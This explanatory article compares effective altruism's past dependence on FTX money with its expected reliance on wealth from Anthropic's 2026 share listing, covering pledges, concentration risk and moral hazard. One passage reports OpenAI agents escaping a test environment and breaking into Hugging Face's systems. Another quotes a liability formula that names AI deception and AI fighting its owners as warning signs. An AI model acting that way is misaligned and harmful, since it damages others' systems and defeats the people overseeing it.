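# The FTX collapse as a warning about effective altruism's reliance on Anthropic wealth

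## The FTX money of 2022 and the Anthropic money of 2026

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and its donors give mainly to global health, animal welfare and work on risks to humanity's survival, including risks from AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, and with it a fund that had become one of the movement's largest sources of money. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Its founders and many of its employees have promised large parts of their holdings to charity, and EA organisations hope to receive some of that money. Since 2025 critics inside and outside the movement have cited the FTX failure as a warning about relying on it.

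Early on, the movement promoted "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Sam Bankman-Fried became the best-known case. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, suggested the idea to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away a large part of his pay. In 2017 he left and started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he founded FTX. By early 2022 investors valued the exchange at $32 billion, and he was telling interviewers that he meant to give away nearly all of his fortune.

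### The Future Fund and the failure of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme funded by Bankman-Fried and other FTX insiders, opened at the end of February 2022. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ran it with a very small staff, and MacAskill advised. They planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June they had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments. They also gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who chose recipients themselves, so many grantees were individuals or tiny projects with no reserves. By September they had committed about $160 million, a figure that includes money promised but not yet paid.

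Bankman-Fried let Alameda spend FTX customers' deposits. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of its assets consisted of FTT, a token FTX had issued. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT. Over three days, customers asked to withdraw about $6 billion. FTX stopped paying them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The run exposed an $8 billion hole in customer accounts, as Grigera Naón (2026) recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

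The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a public statement, they told grantees that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had committed to.

### Unpaid grants, clawbacks and the Effective Ventures settlement

For anyone still waiting on a payment, the loss was immediate. Some grantees had hired people or left jobs on the strength of an award. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker, invited applications from those whose Future Fund money had fallen through, without undertaking to replace it all. (Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are its main funders, and since November 2025 it has gone by the name Coefficient Giving.)

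Grantees who had already been paid faced a slower problem, the risk of a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money paid out before the bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets an estate sue over transfers made in the two years before the filing if the debtor intended to defraud its creditors or, regardless of intent, if the debtor was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return. Grants are exposed on the second ground almost by definition, because the donor gets nothing back. The law protects some charitable gifts, but only those made by natural persons, and much of the FTX giving went through companies. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it made fell inside the two-year window.

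In December 2022 the managers who had taken over FTX invited recipients of its donations to return them voluntarily. They warned that recipients who gave an equal sum to another charity would still owe the estate. This mattered because many people's natural first thought was to give the tainted money away again. The managers did pursue EA-adjacent groups. In October 2023 their lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, of $6.5 million it had received in 2022.

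The largest known settlement with an EA organisation involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other central projects. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX sources in 2022. It had to replace whatever it had already spent with money from other donors or its reserves.

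### The Anthropic money

Anthropic-derived money, meaning donations whose value comes from Anthropic shares, involves much larger sums than the FTX money did. The Future Fund's most ambitious figure was $1 billion in a year. On the day Anthropic set its listing price, the smaller of its two biggest blocks of charitable shares was worth about 70 times that. Very little of this money has reached charities so far. The rest consists of shares and promises about shares, and some of those promises are much firmer than others.

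The largest and least binding pledge comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who have each promised to give away 80% of their personal equity. Together they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. But Anthropic described the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, a phrase discussed in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. No charity could enforce them in court. The founders have not settled the timing or the recipients, and they may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other means.

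The founders could also give their shares away without losing much of their say in the company. They hold a special share, described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Sataua notes that a founder keeps a part in directing those votes while holding as little as 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing. (A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can choose most of the board.) So the founders don't need to keep their stock to keep control, which removes one common reason for delaying a large gift. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in a story carried as ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

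Employees have also pledged shares, and about half of the staff take part in the company's matching program. Anthropic contributes three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every one pledged by newer employees. Canelakes reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares, both at a price of $95 a share. The company booked $541 million for the match in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus. Anthropic pays the match in stock, which dilutes other shareholders' holdings, hence the title of The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The matching shares carry no ordinary vote, but they generally convert into voting shares once an unaffiliated buyer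 acquires them, so a charity should have no trouble selling them.

Many of these gifts pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. Donors give assets to the account and later recommend grants from it. They cannot take the assets back, so these gifts are far more binding than the founders' pledge. But American law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts, and shares can stay in one for years before a working charity receives anything.

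Anthropic controls the remaining channel. In October, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of Anthropic's shares. The prospectus filed eight days later put the contribution at 846,840,960 shares. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity in the legal sense. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Token Runner found that Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out and to whom until the board approves a governance structure. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

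The board may also choose to add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. According to Token Runner's account of the prospectus, the stock must have closed above the milestone price on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before any new issue must also be above it.

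Holders can sell almost none of this stock yet because of the lockup, a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell their shares. For most holders, it lasts up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, which is mid-May 2027, but it could end earlier, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before it ends. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released around the halfway point.

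The sums rise and fall with the market. On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The stock opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. It fell to $73.85 during the following week, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The next morning it reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The morning's high was 33 cents short of the Public Benefit Fund's first milestone price.

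Multiplying the share counts by three of those prices gives an approximate range. The employee row is based on the TechCrunch estimate and is the roughest.

| Channel | Shares | At $73.85 (low, late November) | At $83 (listing) | At $121.04 (close, 3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | 1.35 billion | $100 billion | $112 billion | $164 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $63 billion | $70 billion | $103 billion |
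| Employees' pledges and company match | 0.8 billion | $59 billion | $66 billion | $97 billion |

The combined value of all three rose from roughly $220 billion to more than $360 billion in under two weeks. By this arithmetic, they make up a little under 18% of the company. Anthropic gives the figure as "roughly 20%" in its announcement, without a breakdown.

Some of Anthropic's early investors were already EA donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Any donations they make from those holdings are also Anthropic money. Much less is public about this source than about the others, and the totals above don't include it.

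### How much of it is EA money

These sums do not belong to effective altruism, though some commentary on the listing treats them as its endowment. Anthropic's board controls the Public Benefit Fund, and the only use the company has discussed at any length is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The founders have not decided who will receive their money. Employees choose where their own gifts go, and nobody outside the company knows how they will divide them between EA causes and other causes.

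Anthropic's giving so far looks like ordinary corporate philanthropy. It promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, the community charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. That gift came from outside the Public Benefit Fund. The company has also committed $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. At least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury Secretary. EA grantmakers would not give high priority to any of these causes.

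Still, Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, as Olson (2026) observes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. As early as 2010, Dario Amodei wrote about his own donations for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many EA donors rely on. Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. But if only a twentieth of the employees' pledges and matching shares went to EA organisations, those organisations would receive more than $3 billion at the listing price, about twenty times everything the Future Fund had committed by September 2022.

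### FTX's own stake in Anthropic

The two cases are also directly linked, because Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021, when it was a little-known startup. His 13.5% stake shrank as the company raised more money. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei, who moved in the same technology circles and shared his concern about powerful AI. Grigera Naón writes that Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for many other bets at the time.

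The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for a total of about $1.3 billion to help repay those customers. The buyers included Jane Street, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and the Ford Foundation. (Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street alone paid $1.34 billion, but that figure matches the total for the whole stake.) Just before the listing, the headline estimate of the buyers' windfall was $35 billion. The investment was excellent, but it did not save FTX, because the exchange needed cash within days and a stake in a private company could not supply it.

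Critics draw three arguments from 2022. The first, about concentration, is that a movement that relies on one company's shares can lose much of its funding at once if they fall. The second is about moral hazard, which strictly means taking more risk because others bear the cost, but in this debate also covers the financial incentive donors and grant seekers have to judge Anthropic leniently. The third, about independence and reputation, is that organisations that depend on a company's money may find it hard to criticise the company and will share in any disgrace it suffers.

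## Dependence on the value of one company

A movement's concentration risk depends on how far one company's value could fall, how many of the movement's other funders also rely on that company, and how much recipients have committed before the money reaches them. A charity can survive the ruin of its richest donor if its other donors' wealth doesn't depend on the same company and it hasn't committed money it has yet to receive. Much of effective altruism lacked both protections in 2022.

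Within days of FTX's failure, Jack Lewars, then head of One for the World, which recruits regular donors, wrote that about 85% of the funding EA expected came from two sources, which depended on the value of two or three volatile assets. By his figures, the FTX and Alameda founders' wealth made up an estimated 35% of all the money available to the movement. FTX was also expected to supply 28% to 40% of that year's longtermist grants, which aim to improve humanity's long-run future.

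Lewars complained that people acknowledged the volatility but ignored it in their forecasts, rarely considering a year in which one of the two fortunes shrank quickly. In conversation, the careful claim that money was growing faster than the number of committed people had become the claim that EA was overfunded. Some donors who were earning to give told him they felt undervalued.

The mistaken forecasts harmed people who had acted on them. In a 2026 discussion of AI safety funding, one participant recalled that the Future Fund had roughly doubled the money available to the field. Many people left jobs they had taken to earn money to donate, and started new organisations. When the fund collapsed, funding returned to its old level but more people were competing for it, so grants became much harder to win than before FTX arrived. The participant guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made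 career sacrifices that looked regrettable without the FTX money. This is one person's memory and a rough guess, but it describes a harm that the list of unpaid grants misses, because the added competition also affected applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion warned against treating the company's listing as certain. The listing has since happened, but the same warning applies to the share price and the date when holders can sell. The Associated Press reported in November that nonprofits were not counting on an immediate windfall.

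### Holding at high risk, giving at low risk

Lewars, who now advises large donors, argued in 2026 that many of them take too much risk with their investments and too little with their grants. They keep the money they intend to give in a single company's stock, which is close to the riskiest way to hold it, and then give only to charities with the strongest evidence behind them. His clearest example is AI shareholders. He wants them to diversify their wealth and, as a starting point, suggests giving 70% to well-evidenced work, 20% to 30% to funds that back riskier projects, and up to 10% to long shots. He discloses that he manages a fund that backs riskier projects, so he has an interest in his advice about grants.

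For the first half, Lewars relies on research by Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied about 26,000 US common stocks going back to 1926. Most of them returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and the most common result was a total loss. Just 4% of the companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. These figures show how unusual a stock has to be for holding it alone to pay off over the long run, but they don't give the odds for Anthropic, which is far larger than most of those companies ever were. Lewars also points to July 2026, when semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value.

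Such a fall would directly reduce what charities receive from the Anthropic pledges. TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the company match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. The total changes in proportion to the share price, and Canelakes recalculated it at lower prices.

Suppose a charity has a budget of $10 million. Half comes from Anthropic shareholders who give a fixed number of shares each year, and the charity planned its budget when the share price was $95. The other half stays the same.

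| Share price | Fund, employee pledges and match | Charity's budget | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $156 billion | $10.0 million | none |
| $87.64 (close, 23 November) | $144 billion | $9.6 million | −4% |
| $83 (listing price) | $136 billion | $9.4 million | −6% |
| $41.50 (half the listing price) | $68 billion | $7.2 million | −28% |

The charity could absorb either of the smaller falls by leaving a post or two empty. At half the listing price it loses $2.8 million, and if salaries and rent take up $8 million of its budget, it can no longer pay them. Real donors whose holdings have halved may react more sharply and stop giving until the price recovers. If they all did, the charity would lose the whole $5 million.

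The table's most generous assumption is that half of the charity's income stays steady. If that half comes from a foundation that also owns AI shares, both of the charity's income sources depend on the same market. If the foundation cuts its grants by a quarter in the same slump, the budget drops to $5.9 million, a loss of 41%.

### Coefficient Giving's exposure to AI shares

AI safety organisations are close to being in that position. Sophie Kim, who was helping to set up an advisory service for donors in the field, described its funding in 2026 as dangerously concentrated. She cited figures from early 2025 by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours. More than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from that one source.

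Moskovitz and Tuna made their money from Facebook, now Meta, and the software company Asana, but some of it now depends on Anthropic. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that the couple had a personal fortune of about $10 billion, had put another $10 billion into their foundation, and had moved a $500 million Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. A New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) dates the transfer to early 2025 and puts the stake's current value in the billions. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The latest total in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, $7.94 billion for 2024, predates the transfer.

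The exact exposure is therefore not public, but it is unlikely to be small. A stake of $5 billion, for instance, would equal a quarter of the $20 billion that Coacci reported. Meta is also spending heavily on AI, so a general AI slump would probably reduce the value of the older part of the fortune too.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organisation now expects much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, and that much of it depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". The announcement does not name the assets, though Anthropic shares are the obvious candidate. Because of these expectations, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of its global health and wellbeing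 grants. But it called the increase a one-off surge and warned that the future funding might well not arrive.

Unlike many of the Future Fund's promises, the $1 billion does not depend on a future Anthropic sale. But Coefficient wants recipients to spend it on hiring staff and expanding into new regions so that they can use larger gifts later. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025, expects to approach or pass $1 billion this year, and is working towards several times that. If the larger gifts do not come, some programmes will have to shrink soon after they have grown.

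The same dependence affects the outside groups that examine AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits to investigate. One of the nonprofits, Redwood Research, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for such work will shrink just as the case for it grows stronger.

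The second part of that claim is doubtful. If shares fall because AI progress has stalled, there may be less danger to investigate. AI stock is therefore a hedge for a safety donor, who will be richest when AI is advancing fastest. The worry makes more sense if only Anthropic's shares fall, for example because a rival overtakes it. AI would then keep advancing while many of the people who fund safety work became poorer. The hedge does not work for a malaria charity, because children need bed nets whatever happens to AI.

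### Why Anthropic might be safer than FTX

Defenders of the Anthropic money reply that the company has a real product and real revenue, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* observes. Kim cited a Bloomberg report that annualised revenue had reached $19 billion in early 2026, double the figure from less than four months earlier. The product and revenue are a good reason to think Anthropic is much less likely than FTX was to collapse within a week.

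Revenue is limited evidence that a company's share price will hold, because the price reflects what investors expect the company to earn years from now. Meta had enormous revenue when its shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. That fall shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy in the same period that FTX failed, without any fraud. Meta's shares later recovered, and a funder with billions left could wait for that, but a small charity with a payroll to meet usually can't.

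Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection programme at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from lawfully earned shares. He is right about these gifts, which matter most here, because the shares are the employees' own property, not customers' deposits. Cash grants from the company itself are slightly more exposed to clawback because the two-year rule covers any insolvent giver, but a company that has just raised $81.3 billion is hard to call insolvent.

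Clawbacks, though, were only part of what went wrong in 2022. Had Bankman-Fried been honest and FTX simply gone out of business, the Future Fund would still have left grants unpaid, and people who had quit their jobs would still have had no salary. One person who replied to Kaufman in December 2025 thought the scale of the fraud was strange, but said that "a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company blowing up was decidedly predictable". (The same person put the chance that Anthropic would ever list at 50%. It listed within a year.)

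Holding Anthropic shares has been profitable so far. The company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock in early 2026, soon after a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. Buyers could not get as many shares as they wanted because staff preferred to keep theirs. The listing later valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times as much, although newly issued shares make the gain per share somewhat smaller. Anyone who sold in the spring has less to give away now than if they had held their shares. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which sold its stake in 2024, missed a far larger gain.

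But Bankman-Fried's backers could have said the same in early 2022. A good result does not show that the risk was worth taking. One donor among many can reasonably aim for the best average result and accept large swings if other people's gifts will make up for the losses, but not if those people own the same stock. Lewars, crediting the point to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, notes that a donated dollar will do the most good just after a crash in AI shares, when only donors who diversified will have money to give.

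### Selling, diversifying and giving early

Selling some of the shares is the most direct remedy. It suits employees best, because each holds too little to move the market and the lockup will end for most of them by mid-May. Selling is harder for founders. Lewars himself argued in 2022 that asking the FTX founders to sell could have crashed the company's price and put them off donating, and he preferred to look for additional donors. The founders' pledge, the employees' pledges with the match, and the Public Benefit Fund come to about 3 billion shares, three times as many as Anthropic sold in its record listing. Holders could sell that much only over a long period, and charities would bear the risk of the price falling in the meantime.

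Adding donors reduces this dependence only if their wealth is in different assets. Kim wants more independent grantmakers with different views of AI risk, which would protect a charity if one funder changed its mind. But many of the new donors she has in mind are Anthropic shareholders, so they would spread decisions among more people while tying more of the money to one stock. Coefficient has made some progress in broadening its donor base. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, reported in his annual letter that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, over twice the previous year's amount. He did not say there what those donors' wealth consists of. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how large it might become, because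 Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

A charity has more control over its reserves. The charity in the example could set aside six months' spending, or $5 million. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their listing price, that would cover the charity's shortfall for about 21 months, or about 15 if the second funder also cut back. The charity would have to sell donated shares promptly, since a reserve held in Anthropic stock would shrink just when it was needed. Donors can help by committing funds for longer. Lewars suggests that they work out what they can securely promise over two years, because a large one-off donation can leave a new project worse off than no donation.

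In December 2025, Kaufman advised donors outside Anthropic to give before the new money arrives. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The half that could wait would add about 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year, so Kaufman would give it all now, ideally to help organisations prepare for growth. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail or that its employees might prefer other causes.

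A rough estimate of how much those doubts matter can assume that each doubling of a charity's annual budget does the same amount of good. If the $10 million arrives, giving everything now does more good than splitting the money between this year and next. If it doesn't, and others give $1 million again, giving everything now does slightly less good than splitting, but the loss is only about a ninth of the gain in the first case. Following Kaufman's advice therefore loses little if the new money fails to arrive but existing funding holds steady. It loses much more if a crash also hits existing funders. If others can give only $500,000 next year, the loss is about a quarter larger than the gain in the first case. The more EA's existing funding depends on AI shares, the stronger the case for outside donors to keep some money back.

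## Moral hazard for shareholders, donors and grant seekers

Moral hazard, in the strict sense, means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. A fully insured driver, for example, may park on a street that an uninsured driver would avoid. Critics who say Anthropic is gambling with everyone's lives are accusing it of moral hazard in this sense, even if they don't use the term. People in effective altruism more often mean something looser, the financial incentive to judge Anthropic leniently. Williams (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

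Either problem can occur without the other. An engineer who owns no shares can still help build something that endangers strangers, and a charity director who softens a report to please a donor may endanger nobody.

### Bets whose losses fall on other people

Bankman-Fried publicly explained his attitude to risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours and a talk to Stanford students. He argued that a donor, unlike someone buying houses, doesn't run out of good uses for money until he has given away at least $100 billion or so, and should therefore choose whatever pays most on average. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. By Bankman-Fried's reasoning, the donor should take the gamble because it is worth $1.5 billion on average. He told the students that anyone earning to give who had more than a 30% chance of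 reaching their target was almost certainly not being ambitious enough.

Soon after FTX collapsed, a writer who disclosed indirect links to Bankman-Fried's companies argued that this philosophy had been central to the collapse and had been encouraged by leading effective altruists.

1. Each extra dollar a donor gives away does about as much good as the last.
2. The donor should therefore take any bet that raises the average amount given, even one that will probably fail.
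3. The donor can't lose more than everything he owns. Any further loss falls on customers, creditors or strangers.
4. A donor who counts only his future donations will therefore accept some bets that do more harm than good.

Moral hazard enters at the third step. Suppose the 10% gamble also costs customers $1 billion whenever it fails. On average, charities gain $500 million and customers lose $900 million, but a donor who looks only at his donations still takes the bet. A donor who counts the customers' losses also takes it if he believes a donated dollar does twice as much good as a dollar in a customer's account. Altruists therefore need to do more than count everyone's losses. They also need a rule against gambling with other people's money without consent, which Bankman-Fried broke.

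The same writer doubted the first premise and thought Bankman-Fried might have done more good by stopping once he had a billion dollars to give. They also didn't accuse the movement of encouraging dishonesty, and thought it valued integrity more than most groups do. 80,000 Hours had told ambitious people to limit their downside risks, but the backup plans it discussed protected only the person taking the risk, not the customers and charities that might come to depend on that person.

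Companies usually grow more cautious as they get larger. Their founders have more to lose and care more about what they have built, while investors, customers and regulators push them to be careful. The writer believed that altruistic reasoning had weakened the founders' caution at FTX, and that secrecy and the newness of the cryptocurrency business had weakened the outside pressure. Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their shares, could in principle reason about risk as Bankman-Fried did. But a listed company has to disclose far more than FTX did, and many more people watch it.

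### From FTX's customers to everyone

In May 2026 Abraham Rowe, who was leaving his job to start a charity, published a worried essay about how the coming Anthropic money would affect effective altruism. One person who replied thought he had missed the larger problem, which was that Anthropic was "far far worse than FTX" because its work put the whole world at risk of extinction. FTX's losses fell mainly on people who had chosen to open an account, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had no dealings with Anthropic.

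Some Anthropic staff agree about the danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that technology of this kind would destroy humanity's future, and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help.

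Moral hazard doesn't require a crime. A factory can obey every law and still pollute its neighbours' air. The usual reply to the comparison with FTX is that Bankman-Fried committed fraud, while Anthropic runs a lawful business. Rowe makes this point too, and says that many of the people he has met at Anthropic are thoughtful and generous. The reply answers any suggestion that Anthropic is another FTX in the criminal sense, but not the concern about moral hazard.

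A better answer to the charge of moral hazard is that staff believe their work reduces the danger. One employee who joined in 2021 called the job an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity, and promised to quit if that stopped being true. If such employees are right, Anthropic makes strangers safer and the charge fails. But if another leading company mainly speeds up the race, strangers carry a risk they never accepted while shareholders collect the profits. FTX's history can't settle this disagreement, which depends on what AI companies would have done without Anthropic.

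Unlike a careless insured driver, Anthropic's employees have a strong selfish reason to avoid an extinction, because it would kill them too. But they share the gains with far fewer people than the eight billion who would share the loss.

Anyone who extends the argument from FTX to Anthropic must also show that Anthropic's leaders think as Bankman-Fried did. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) begins the case against effective altruism with Bankman-Fried and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Shared friends and early donations don't establish that Anthropic's leaders share Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk, and the leaders deny belonging to the movement.

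The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed governing advanced AI through widely owned shares in the companies that build it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of extinction, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to punish people afterwards for responding to existing incentives, and that moral praise and blame might be better tools.

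Another participant suggested making AI companies bear more of the cost, using a formula from the economist Robin Hanson. A company whose AI caused certain kinds of harm would owe damages of D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above one. N is how many of eight listed warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include intentional deception and an AI fighting its owners for control. If F were 2, three warning signs would multiply the damages by eight. Companies might have to buy insurance, because the damages could exceed everything they owned. Such a law would give them a strong reason to prevent near misses, but it would still depend on a near miss happening first, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

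### Turning down a stake in Anthropic

Dai had turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He didn't want to signal that founding another AI company was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour, in what he thought as well as what he said. When he described this in 2025, Anthropic was planning a round that would value it at $170 billion.

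One person replied that he could have bought the shares and still criticised the company publicly. His money would have been a trivial part of its funding, and withholding it took nothing from the founders. The same person warned against a "purity spiral", in which members of a group compete to show the strictest principles.

Someone else disagreed on almost every point. This critic argued that early investors mattered more than later ones, partly because Anthropic recruited its first staff on the strength of its reputation among people worried about AI. The critic also argued that an investor who criticised the company could expect to miss out on later rounds, and that owning the shares was "a huge moral hazard to yourself". Supporting a regulation that lowered Anthropic's value would cost the investor a great deal of money, and people on the company's side would have more reason to apply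 pressure. The critic still thought that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice.

Jaan Tallinn, who led that first round, has defended his policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. He believed Anthropic would have raised the money without him, and he did not see that the world would clearly have been better if he had declined. But he accepted Dai's worry about signalling approval and said it had made him hesitate at the time. Someone in that discussion suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before buying its shares. This would take little effort, and anyone could later compare those concerns with what the investor said once the shares were worth billions.

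### Carlsmith's equity

The same problem is worse for employees, because their judgments can change what the company does. When Carlsmith announced his move, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting shares. The reader argued that someone who helps evaluate an AI system should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to release.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares could bias his beliefs, and even with perfectly accurate beliefs he might want something different from what was best for the world. He admitted that refusing the shares would do much to solve the problem. But he wanted the money, partly to donate and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to choose his work. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job. He would also try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see the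 shares lose value.

Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models, thought the danger was smaller. He could not remember thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Another participant objected that people often don't notice what influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but said friendships, status and the pleasure of being an insider probably biased him far more than equity did. If he is right, paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove only a small part of the problem.

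Thomas has legally committed half of his shares to charity. That removes much of his selfish motive to keep the share price high, but the company's matching program creates an altruistic one. Consider an early employee with 1,000 shares who pledges 500, the most that Anthropic will match. The company adds 1,500, so charities receive 2,000 shares and the employee keeps 500. If a safety decision lowers the share price by $10, the employee loses $5,000 and the charities lose $20,000. The pledge makes a high share price more important to someone who cares about those charities.

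The employee who joined in 2021 had anticipated this. He wrote down what would make him quit, and resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

Anthropic also raises the subject with job applicants. One told reporters they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An applicant risks no money by giving a thoughtful answer, so the answer is weak evidence of what they would do a few years later with several million dollars at stake.

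### People who want the money

Grant seekers feel this pull even if they own no shares. In April 2022, about seven months before FTX failed, a member of the movement complained that people were boasting online of winning grants by pretending to care about its causes. Some had set up chat groups to help one another game applications. One fellowship was offering $50,000 with no conditions, which the member saw as an invitation to cheat.

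The blogger jenn collected complaints like these in December 2025, when people had begun to expect that Anthropic's staff would soon be able to sell shares. In jenn's view, the FTX collapse had cut short a conversation about what abundant money does to a community that relies on trust, and nobody had finished it. But jenn also quoted a 2024 essay suggesting that some effective altruists were still drawn to travel, adventure and the company of famous people. If those habits persisted when money was scarcer, plentiful money can't be their only cause.

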